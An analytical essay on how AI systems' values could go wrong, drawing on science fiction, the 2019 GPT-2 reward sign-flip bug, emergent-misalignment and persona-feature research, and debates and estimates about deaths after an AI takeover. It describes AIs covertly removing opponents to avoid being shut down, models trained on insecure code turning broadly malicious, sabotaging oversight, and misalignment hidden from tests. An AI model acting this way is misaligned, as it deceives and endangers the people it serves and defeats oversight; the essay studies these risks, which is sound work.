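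He made one exception, for himself. Unless he asked, the humanoids could not touch him, enter any place where he was, or limit his freedom. But when he went to rewrite the Directive, which could have helped everyone else, they blocked his way, and when he persisted they ignored the exception and put him on a ship. After that they mostly respected it again. When they once caught him returning with weapons to destroy the central brain, they altered the minds of the men with him but let him go.

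Resistance also led the humanoids to tighten their control. They took the attempt on Sledge's life as proof that their defences were too weak, and prepared to move the planet's entire population to other worlds.

At the end of the story, Sledge and Underhill build a new weapon, and it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and believes that he only imagined inventing them. As a humanoid drives Underhill home, he hurriedly assures it that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. Then he folds his hands, because there is nothing left for him to do. If the humanoids judge happiness by what people tell them, the threat of surgery will raise reported happiness even among people they never operate on.

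### Williamson's account, and the sequel

Williamson discussed the story's origins in conversations from the mid-1980s, published by Larry McCaffery (1991) as *An Interview with Jack Williamson*. He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made him think that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. The plot grew out of an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive conditions that he couldn't. In his notes, he described the theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

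Much later he recognised a more personal source. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, bears and kidnappers. She kept him too long in a crib he called a "psychological prison". He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them, which left him with a lasting distrust of benevolent protection. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI maternal instincts, using the same relationship between mother and child as a model of safety.

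Williamson told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. He also agreed with McCaffery's suggestion that the humanoids could stand for anything protective that becomes constricting, even a seat belt, which makes the robots an extreme example of a general human problem.

The sequel, *The Humanoids*, ran as a magazine serial in 1948 and came out as a book in 1949. Its hero, the scientist Clay Forester, joins psychic rebels fighting the humanoids. Other characters argue that people need such guardians. By the end, the humanoids have gained power over minds and changed Forester, who now believes in them.

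John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, had suggested the psychic powers. Moskowitz describes him as supplying writers with plots and demanding elaborate rewrites. Williamson had first meant the humanoids to learn these powers and use them to brainwash humanity completely. He intended the ending to be tragic, told from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into believing they were happy, but he admitted that it came out ambiguous. He saw about 50 newspaper reviews, and no two reviewers understood it the same way. McCaffery thought the humanoids had lost.

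A person whose mind has been successfully altered and a person who has sincerely changed his mind would describe their experience in much the same words. This difficulty doesn't arise in "With Folded Hands" because the story stays with Underhill, whose mind is still his own. Forester's approval is much harder to judge, as would be the approval of anyone whose preferences an AI had shaped. Williamson tried to work out an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

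### Rules and orders

Asimov gave a similar problem a happier ending in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four Machines manage the world economy under his First Law, which forbids robots to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Small errors appear in their work, and each reduces the influence of someone who opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines apply the law to humanity as a whole, and since they believe humanity needs them, they gently remove from power anyone who might get rid of them. They do as little damage as possible and never announce what they are doing.

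The politician who hears this calls it horrible, and Calvin answers that it may be wonderful. People no longer control their future, but she thinks they never did, because economic forces they didn't understand had always governed them. Asimov gives her the stronger argument. The Machines have much the same power as the humanoids and use it far more sparingly, so the two stories differ mainly in whether they present that power as a loss in itself.

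Roger Williams took the same laws to an extreme in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel he wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002. Prime Intellect, a computer bound by the Three Laws, discovers how to alter physical reality and uses this power to abolish death. People can have almost anything they ask for except permanent death. The main character, Caroline, passes the time by having herself killed in elaborate ways, and the machine revives her each time. For Williams, nothing a person does in this world can matter any more. Unlike the humanoids, Prime Intellect allows nearly every pleasure and danger, so people keep most of their liberty even though their actions no longer have consequences.

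In Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), a ship's autopilot keeps humans in space because nobody has cancelled an old order. Humans left a polluted Earth for what was meant to be a short cruise. When the clean-up failed, the head of the company that ran the ships secretly told their autopilots never to return. Seven hundred years later, the passengers are too fat to walk easily and spend their days in floating chairs looking at screens. A living plant shows that Earth can support life again, but the autopilot follows the order and tells the captain that they will survive where they are. The captain says he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live, and switches the autopilot off by hand. This failure is the easiest to correct because the captain can still reach the machine's off switch.

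### Values with a part missing

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars* (1961), the astronaut Hal Bregg comes home after 127 years. No machine rules the society he finds, but it gives every child a medical treatment that makes violence almost impossible. The treatment has ended murder and war, but people have also lost their taste for risk. Robots do anything dangerous, and hardly anyone sees the point of exploring space. Nobody meant to remove courage, but it was lost along with violence, and the treated generations are badly placed to miss it.

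Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) describes a similar omission involving an AI. A man called a "wise fool" raises the AI to make people happy. He teaches it that love and hard work matter more than wealth, and adds 107 precautions. It must not want to lie, arrange people's lives for them or tamper with their minds, which rules out the humanoids' surgery.

The AI then concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially designed partners could. It sends all the men to Mars and the women somewhere far away, makes everyone young again, and creates an ideal companion for each person. Stephen Grass, who is happily married, wakes up beside his new companion. When he protests, the AI tells him that it knows exactly what people would have wanted it to do but wasn't programmed to care. The fool had known that people can be wrong about what will make them happy,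 so he never listed their objections as a reason for the AI to stop.

One precaution works. The AI must shut down once 90 per cent of humanity has asked for its death, and that happens within minutes of its meeting Stephen. By then it has already made its changes, and nothing in the list of precautions requires it to undo them. Stephen has lost his wife and daughter, perhaps for decades, and the AI's creations remain.

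### Consent as the remaining safeguard

A designer who had read that story might add a rule that nothing happens to people without their agreement. "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), *My Little Pony* fan fiction by Iceman, explores what could follow. An AI named CelestAI runs an online game, and its goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. The best way to do that is to copy people's minds into the game, which destroys their brains. Its maker has forbidden it to copy or directly alter anyone's mind without consent.

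CelestAI obeys the rule but becomes very good at getting people to say yes, tailoring what it says to each person's longings and fears. As more people leave, the world outside becomes emptier and harder to live in, which gives those who first refused more reason to accept. Inside, people get friends, satisfying work and nearly everything else they value, but only as ponies. CelestAI eventually takes apart the Earth, and then other planets, for computing material. People can no longer choose a future without CelestAI, though the story leaves readers to decide how much humanity has lost.

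Over six decades, the cause of the machines' failure in these stories changed. Williamson's humanoids fail simply by applying a short rule without limit. Yudkowsky's AI has a long description of happiness that omits one crucial thing, and CelestAI has to secure agreement but can manufacture it. The change was gradual, and the older ideas never disappeared. *WALL-E* came out only a year before "Failed Utopia #4-2", and Williamson's humanoids were already winning people over with free trials and glossy brochures in 1947.

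### Fiction as evidence

A story can show that a proposed rule permits something its author never intended. Anyone who wants an AI to keep people safe and happy has to explain what in that instruction would forbid the humanoids' operations. The example tests the instruction even if nothing like it ever happens, much as the experience machine tests a theory of welfare without being built. Stories can also make a failure easier to picture than a formula does, which may help designers notice it.

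These stories are poor guides to how likely a failure is. Williamson told McCaffery that a writer may choose the least probable event just because it is unexpected, and compared the average science fiction author to a stage magician. Adding detail also makes a story more convincing but less probable. A plot that needs five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, has a 1 in 32 chance of coming true.

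Writers also need conflict. In his essay "Serious Stories" (2009), which *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* quotes, Yudkowsky notes that books on writing insist on it. An AI that looked after people well and let them overrule it would give a novelist little to work with, so the scarcity of such AIs in fiction is not evidence that they are hard to build. Readers also disagree about which of these futures are bad. *My favorite depiction of utopia* lists both "Friendship Is Optimal" and "Failed Utopia #4-2" among its "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" worlds.

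The need for a human viewpoint distorts the picture further. Sledge has to keep his memory or nobody could tell Underhill what the humanoids are, and the AI on Mars has to leave Stephen's mind alone or he could not be horrified. Designers have no reason to expect a real system to spare a witness. If an AI killed everyone in an afternoon, the reader would have no character left to follow, and the author would have to tell the story from outside as a history, as AI 2027 does. Novels and films therefore contain far more near misses than extinctions, and would even if extinction were much more likely.

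## Reversed and corrupted values

The machines in these stories act on an incomplete version of human values or apply those values badly. An AI might instead have a complete and accurate account of what people value and pursue the opposite.

Suppose V(x) measures how good any outcome x is for people, and the AI brings about the outcome with the highest V(x). A sign flip is an error that puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI then brings about the outcome with the highest −V(x), which is the one with the lowest V(x). It needs no new information to do this, because a list that ranks outcomes from best to worst also shows which is worst.

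A sign flip is most dangerous when the values are accurate. Reversing the goal of a paperclip maker gives a machine that gets rid of paperclips. Reversing a goal that only counts smiles might give a world of frowns, or one without faces. But an AI with an exact V would need to know which losses people find hardest to bear in order to prevent them, and with the sign flipped it would use that knowledge to cause them.

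### The 2019 sign flip

OpenAI has described a real sign flip in a small language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers fitted a reward model r to these choices, then trained GPT-2 to maximise

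R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the passage and y is the continuation. The model in training gives y the probability π(y|x), and the original model gives it ρ(y|x). If training has made a continuation 20 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) is about 3, and the model loses about 3β points. The average of this penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models.

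The penalty kept the model within the range where the reward model was reliable. It also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers were not judging because they looked only at style. In a test that used an automatic sentiment score instead of human choices, a model trained without the penalty wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

During the project, a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model then aimed for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. They don't show the faulty code, and putting a single minus sign in front of the whole formula would have rewarded the model for drifting away from natural text. Their account makes sense if the second flip cancelled the first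 for the penalty alone, leaving

−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

On this reading, the second error made the result worse, because a model with only the first would have written gibberish.

Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the tone was positive, to keep such text out of the model's writing. As a result, the reversed model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it started from.

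The researchers were asleep during the training run, so they noticed the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers halt the production line, could have prevented this by allowing any labeller to stop training.

The output that OpenAI described as "maximally bad" was bad only by the standard the labellers had been given. GPT-2 had no general account of human values to reverse, and it could only produce text. The incident does show that a reversed system can stay competent if the error leaves intact the parts that make it competent.

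### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Training can also damage a model's values without anyone flipping a sign. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks…* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

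After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Such broad bad behaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. Answers from models trained this way included claims that AIs should enslave humans and suggestions that a bored user try expired medicines and that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The figure was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

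The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. This training did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intention. A model that learns to sabotage trusting users may be learning to act like someone who wishes people harm.

The effect also occurs without code. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, which led it to favour numbers such as 666. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data.

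The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the 20 per cent for GPT-4o falls to 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change the rate substantially, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

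### The villain in the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components. They compared about 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested the 1,000 that looked most promising. One of the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

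When OpenAI's researchers strengthened this component in the original GPT-4o, the model began to answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ten quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

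Later work supports parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar components to stories about villains and domination in web text. Strengthening individual components in well-behaved models raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model generated from them did. Nadaf found a related structure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow task.

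Nadaf's results give less support to the finding that a legitimate reason for writing insecure code reduces misalignment. Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a measurement of the first training step. One independent researcher's study of one small model doesn't overturn the finding for GPT-4o, but the effect of a legitimate reason may not hold for every model.

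It is also uncertain how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers by training on just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths evened out, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would think the model was repaired. Prompts that resembled the original training still brought the misalignment out.

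### When cheating spreads

Insecure code and bad advice are artificial training data because developers would not normally choose them. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a high score without doing the task, is a more realistic starting point. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on their main test of misalignment. However, it deceived people more than before, was more likely to sabotage oversight, and had a more active toxic persona component.

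Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which learning to game harmless tasks led to emergent misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned by small models carried over to tasks they had not trained on. That is weaker evidence of corrupted values, because a model can cheat at many tasks without having malicious values. These experiments suggest that flaws in an ordinary reward could have harmful effects beyond the behaviour they directly encourage, though the effects vary with the training.

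### How close this comes to a sign flip

Emergent misalignment resembles a sign flip in how little it takes to cause it. A model's knowledge of how a villain acts can help it either avoid that behaviour or produce it. Wang and colleagues could make a model's behaviour better or worse using the same pattern of internal activity, depending on whether they added or subtracted it. They also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, using only scores for the model's answers, which gave no information about what a malicious character would say elsewhere. They take this as a sign that the model already represented such behaviour and that training could easily draw on it.

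The results are much less uniform than a sign flip would produce. A perfect maximiser of −V would give the worst possible answer every time, whereas most of GPT-4o's answers remained acceptable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage varied from question to question, and could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues call the models' behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". The models seem to imitate a fictional villain, for example by recommending a bank robbery, rather than search for the outcome people would hate most.

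### Slower corruption

Fine-tuning on harmless data can worsen a flaw that a model already has. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained for internal use to answer every request. It sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Fine-tuning on ordinary text written by people made this more common, though the problem stayed narrow.

A more capable AI might also damage its values by thinking about them. Habryka, for example, worries that kindness could come to mean something very different after long reflection. Suppose an AI learns kindness from cases where easing distress, respecting people's wishes and telling the truth all go together. It then meets a widower who is grieving and doesn't want to stop. Looking for a consistent principle, the AI decides that kindness was always about easing distress, and that respecting wishes was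 a rough way of achieving this. It removes his grief, and later discourages close attachments because they lead to grief.

At each step the AI could believe that it was understanding kindness better, so it would have no reason to stop even if, as Bostrom argues, agents protect their goals. The steps could also be too small for anyone to notice. If each revision kept 95 per cent of the AI's remaining agreement with people about what is kind, and none of the lost agreement returned, about 36 per cent would be left after 20 revisions. The result would probably be an ordinary near miss, such as people kept calm and alone for their own good, rather than the opposite of kindness.

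Reflection has also improved human values, for instance by leading people to sympathise with strangers. Forbidding an AI to reconsider its values would therefore preserve its mistakes as well as its kindness. No experiment has yet shown whether a very capable AI's values would improve or decay if it reflected on them, so this part of the argument relies on judgement.

### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

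To limit the harm from a reversal, Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that designers should keep an AI's design far from any that would cause an outcome worse than one where the AI quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. He calls the risk of such an outcome "hyperexistential". An AI that contains V breaks this rule because its design is so close to that of an AI that maximises −V. It is also open to extortion, since another agent could threaten to bring about whatever V ranks lowest.

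One apparent remedy is for designers to add a decoy, W, to the AI's goal, making it U = V + W, where W treats some meaningless event as the worst thing that could happen. Yudkowsky's example is a particular code being written on a piece of paper. The table uses invented values to show what the decoy would do.

| Outcome | V | W | Normal goal, V + W | Whole goal reversed, −(V + W) | Only V reversed, −V + W |
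|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies quickly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People suffer for ever | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Space fills with the marked paper | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

An AI's goal can include a decoy, which rates making paper as worse than any human suffering. If the AI works as intended, it makes people flourish. If an error reverses the whole goal, the AI fills space with paper, which is no worse for people than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would likewise threaten to make paper instead of threatening to hurt people. But the decoy doesn't help if the error reverses only V, the part of the goal that represents human values, because the AI then chooses endless suffering.

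Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason. A working AI would realise that nobody would ever make the paper if its own goal did not mention it. The easiest way to prevent the paper from being made would be to leave W out of its successor's goal, which would remove the protection. Designers could instead choose an event that they don't care about but that would happen anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, but the designers would have to weight W carefully, or the AI might neglect people to prevent the event.

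He prefers not to represent the worst outcomes at all. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. It would not have a full description of human values. If it learned from examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. In the table, eternal suffering would score 0, the same as a quick death. A reversed AI might still kill everyone, but its goal would give it no reason to prefer suffering. OpenAI's labellers did nearly the opposite when they followed a rule that singled out one kind of text as especially bad.

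Yudkowsky considers the worst outcomes easier to avoid than ordinary catastrophe because they are much smaller targets. He doesn't think designers can keep an AI as far from ordinary catastrophe, because anything powerful enough to save the world is also close to something that could destroy it.

The proposal has a drawback, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Arbital, the website that published the article. An AI that scores death and endless suffering equally would have no preference if it had to choose between them. It would also have no reason to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since a preference is a comparison. To learn that someone values being free of pain, the AI would have to compare this with being in pain.

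The second objection applies more strongly to systems that learn values in general than to a system with a few limited tasks. Today's language models are trained on many descriptions of suffering, so designers can hardly keep that information out of them. Designers could still try to keep it out of the goal, as Yudkowsky suggests, but the persona experiments show that a little training can make a model behave in the bad ways it has learned about.

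### How likely is a reversal?

Developers might catch a sign flip long before it could do any harm. A system usually learns gradually, so a reversed one would start to behave badly while it was still too weak to hide its behavior or resist being switched off. Many such errors would also stop it from learning anything useful. The GPT-2 incident partly supports this argument, since the researchers found the bug and nobody was hurt. But they found it only after training had ended, and a more capable system could do more serious harm overnight than writing offensive text.

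Early detection would help less if the error came after training. For example, designers could build an AI that already understood the world before it read its goal from a separate file. A wrong sign in that file would affect an already capable system, which might hide the problem. Current language models have no such file, so this danger depends on a design that developers may never use.

The online essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* offers another argument that an accidental hell is very unlikely. Describing a perfect world to an AI would take many thousands of bits of information, and describing a hell would take about as many, so developers who could build a hell could almost certainly build a perfect world. If their tools were too crude for either, the AI's goals would be nearly random and it would simply kill everyone.

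The argument shows why a crude AI is unlikely to produce a hell by chance. It applies much less to skilled developers who make a mistake, because once they have specified the perfect world, reversing the sign is enough to specify its opposite. Ziegler and colleagues knew how to train a cheerful model but trained its reverse by mistake. To use invented numbers, if developers have a 30 per cent chance of learning to specify V and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of an uncorrected reversal, the overall risk is 3 in 100,000. The essay's argument concerns only the first number. Even a risk this small might matter if the outcome were bad enough, which is the concern behind Tomasik's expected-value calculation.

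Specifying a hell may also take less information than specifying a utopia. If Yudkowsky is right that losing a single value can ruin a utopia, designers of a good future have to get many things right. An AI whose only goal was to cause pain would need to understand pain and keep its victims alive, but it would not need to know anything about friendship or art. Most errors, however, would not give an AI that goal.

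The essay itself puts more weight on the risk that people will deliberately choose a terrible goal. Anyone able to align an AI with universal flourishing could also align it with cruelty or revenge, and the essay argues that governments, the public and most powerful individuals are unlikely to choose well. It concludes that a small group of altruistic people should decide, and that others should not learn how much is at stake. A reader replied that the real task is to prevent anyone from ever having such total control. Leaving the worst outcomes out of an AI's goal would offer little protection against someone who wanted them, because that person could put them back.

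## Would a small amount of care be enough?

An AI that cared about people only slightly might still leave them alone if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. Christiano and Soares argued about this possibility in a long online exchange about an AI that has taken control of the world and mostly wants things that have nothing to do with people. Christiano thinks such a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions and that people should try hard to avoid it. He objects only to treating everyone's death as nearly certain.

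### What it would cost to spare people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why a wholly indifferent AI would leave nobody alive. Plants and animals contain energy it could use, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect solar power, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival.

Christiano replied that these gains are tiny for an AI that will spread through space. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of the gain would come from speed. Industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth liveable might delay the AI by about a month. The AI would permanently lose some resources during that delay, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. If one reachable galaxy in 5 billion were lost each year,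 a month's delay would lose one in 60 billion.

A month's delay is a small loss only for an AI with no competitors. If several AIs were fighting over resources, one that paused to protect people could lose its whole share to the others. Christiano considers this the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no other way to be sure of winning.

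### The argument from human kindness

Christiano's case that an AI might pay this small price runs as follows:

1. A secure AI could spare people for between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.
2. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want.
3. Soares and Yudkowsky seem confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would make it a million times less kind than humans, and they have no good reason for such confidence.
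4. So nobody should be confident that an AI would care too little to spare people.

He uses "kindness" to mean caring, at least slightly, about whether existing weak agents get what they want. Someone who merely liked the look of cows might replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects. A kind person tries to find out what the cows want and avoids doing anything the cows would think crazy if they understood it.

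Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which makes a millionth about $100 million. People easily spend that much protecting animals but, as others in the discussion pointed out, they spend far more raising and killing them for food. A slight concern for animals has not protected them where people wanted something else from them. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has no use for people and no reason to fear them.

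The argument also relies on a single example, humans, who might be unusually kind and mistake their own kindness for a general rule. Christiano answers that any species building a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so people did not pick the question because they happen to be kind. By contrast, someone who predicted that AIs would love art because humans do would be mistaking a human peculiarity for a general rule.

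Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that may have made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place. He concludes that an AI would almost certainly not repeat them. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten causes can each produce some kindness, and each has an even chance of occurring, only one species in 1,024 would have none of them. This calculation holds only if the causes are independent, but an AI that never had relatives or needed allies might lack several at once. Christiano thinks an AI's training could supply other causes, such as imitating kind people.

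He does find one argument against his view compelling. Most of human evolution happened before people were smart enough to reason their way around kindness, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness repeatedly lowered the AI's reward, the AI would eventually stop being kind.

### Pseudokindness and its many readings

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks "satisfying their preferences" could mean too many things. In the attitude Christiano describes, an AI gives some share of its resources to satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents, however it interprets that. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because the word "kindness" suggests more than the definition guarantees.

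Soares suggests that a pseudokind AI that served only a baby's present wants might never let the baby grow up. With adults, the AI could go by what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares thinks that only something close to the last would reliably turn out well, and that it is a narrow target among the possible interpretations.

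The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples of an AI that cares about "free people getting what they want" but gets the details wrong. These examples include the nematode paradise, government by the values of the 2020s, and a humanity that matures only in the ways the AI prefers. The table adds four more, arranged by what the AI would have to decide.

| Decision | One possible answer | Result |
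|---|---|---|
| Which wishes to grant | Any wish, within a small budget | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction |
| How to stop people killing each other | Keep them apart and grant limited wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
| Which desires to satisfy | All of them, including spite and revenge | Cruelty that people might have outgrown fills the world |
| What to preserve | Digital copies of brains, left to themselves | The first to master the system rules it permanently |

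Some of these readings are less plausible, or less bad, than others. An AI that granted a wish for humanity's destruction would frustrate the preferences of nearly everyone else, so it would fail by its own standard unless it considered each wish separately. Living under the values of the 2020s for thousands of years would be a serious loss, but many people would choose it over death. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how likely each reading is, and a long list of bad readings doesn't make a good one improbable. If training made one sensible reading much easier to learn than the rest, an AI would probably learn that one, however many alternatives there were.

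Soares also doubts that humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings who understood friendship. He expects that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply granting its wishes. Humans might not devote even a tiny share of their resources to what the aliens themselves wanted, because they would always see a better use for those resources. If he is right, Christiano can't use human generosity to show that powerful agents respect what weaker ones want, because it is evidence that powerful agents remake weaker ones according to their own ideals.

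### Asking the people being helped

Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help others this way, and that they would try something else if the creatures they were helping hated the help. He allows that some utilitarians might impose a "benefit" that its recipients considered as bad as murder, but he thinks such people are unusual. Most people who try to respect someone's preferences give weight to autonomy, and they can avoid killing that person without a complete theory of what the person would want after long reflection.

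Soares worried instead that the creatures might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as Mira could reach her one quiet room through ten small changes. His example was teenagers who are given the power to commit themselves permanently to their foolish philosophies. An AI could consult people at every stage and still ruin them by giving them power before they were wise enough to use it.

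Consultation would therefore rule out the crudest failures, such as killing people who say they want to live, but not gradual ones. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, suggested starting from strict non-intervention, in which the AI sets aside some resources for people and their surroundings and otherwise leaves them alone, so it doesn't need to interpret their wishes. But Nesov noted that people left alone can still destroy themselves, for instance by building another dangerous AI. To prevent this, the AI would have to restrict them, which is a step back towards custody.

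By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a random misaligned AI to keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them. He thought preferences about existing agents might be common enough to give this outcome a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, but was unsure where he would settle. This small concession raised his estimate of the chance of a near miss without much raising that of a good outcome. He still doubted that an AI would "do right by" people in the way they would recognise. Christiano thought that way of caring seemed natural enough for other minds to share, and Soares regarded this as their main disagreement. Neither could point to an AI with the necessary power, so both were extrapolating from humans.

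### Little care and mistaken care

A small weight on the right value has very different effects from a large weight on the wrong one. Suppose an AI gives people a share s of its resources and spends the rest on something else, and it tries to maximise

(1 − w)(1 − s) + w ln s.

Here w is the weight the AI gives to people's welfare, and the logarithm means that the first resources help them most. The best choice is s = w / (1 − w), which is almost exactly w when w is small. An AI with a weight of one billionth would therefore give people about a billionth of everything it controlled, which could be a whole galaxy. People could live extremely well on that, even though they would have lost nearly all of the universe.

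This good result depends on ln s measuring welfare as people themselves would judge it. Suppose instead that the AI values people edited to suit its tastes, or an idealised human of the kind Habryka describes. A larger w would make the AI spend more on these beings without making them any more like the people it started with. The AI would fill a galaxy with edited people if this distorted value had a billionth of the weight, and the universe if it had nearly all of it. Soares worries that an AI would care both slightly and in the wrong way, leaving people a small share of the future that they could not enjoy.

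### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50 per cent of living people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

His definition of death includes changing people without their informed consent in ways they would consider as bad as death, or that make them extremely different people. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of the AI would meet this definition. So would copying someone's mind into a computer without consent, unless the person would accept it on reflection. Many near misses would therefore add to his death toll even if every human body survived. However, people held in comfortable custody would count as alive.

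Greenblatt agrees with Christiano about how much an AI would give up by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would reduce its eventual resources by well under a billionth. How people survived might depend on how much the AI was willing to give up. Preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI willing to give up less could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, and one willing to give up only about a trillionth might keep them as digital copies.

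He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because it expected to bargain with other civilisations that did. He allows a 20 per cent chance that this motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, be caught in a race with other AIs, or never get round to such a minor goal, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that slight care protects people from industrial expansion. After adjusting for AIs that care more or don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at the first row of this table.

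| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion does not cause extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points, bringing the expected death toll to about half of all people.

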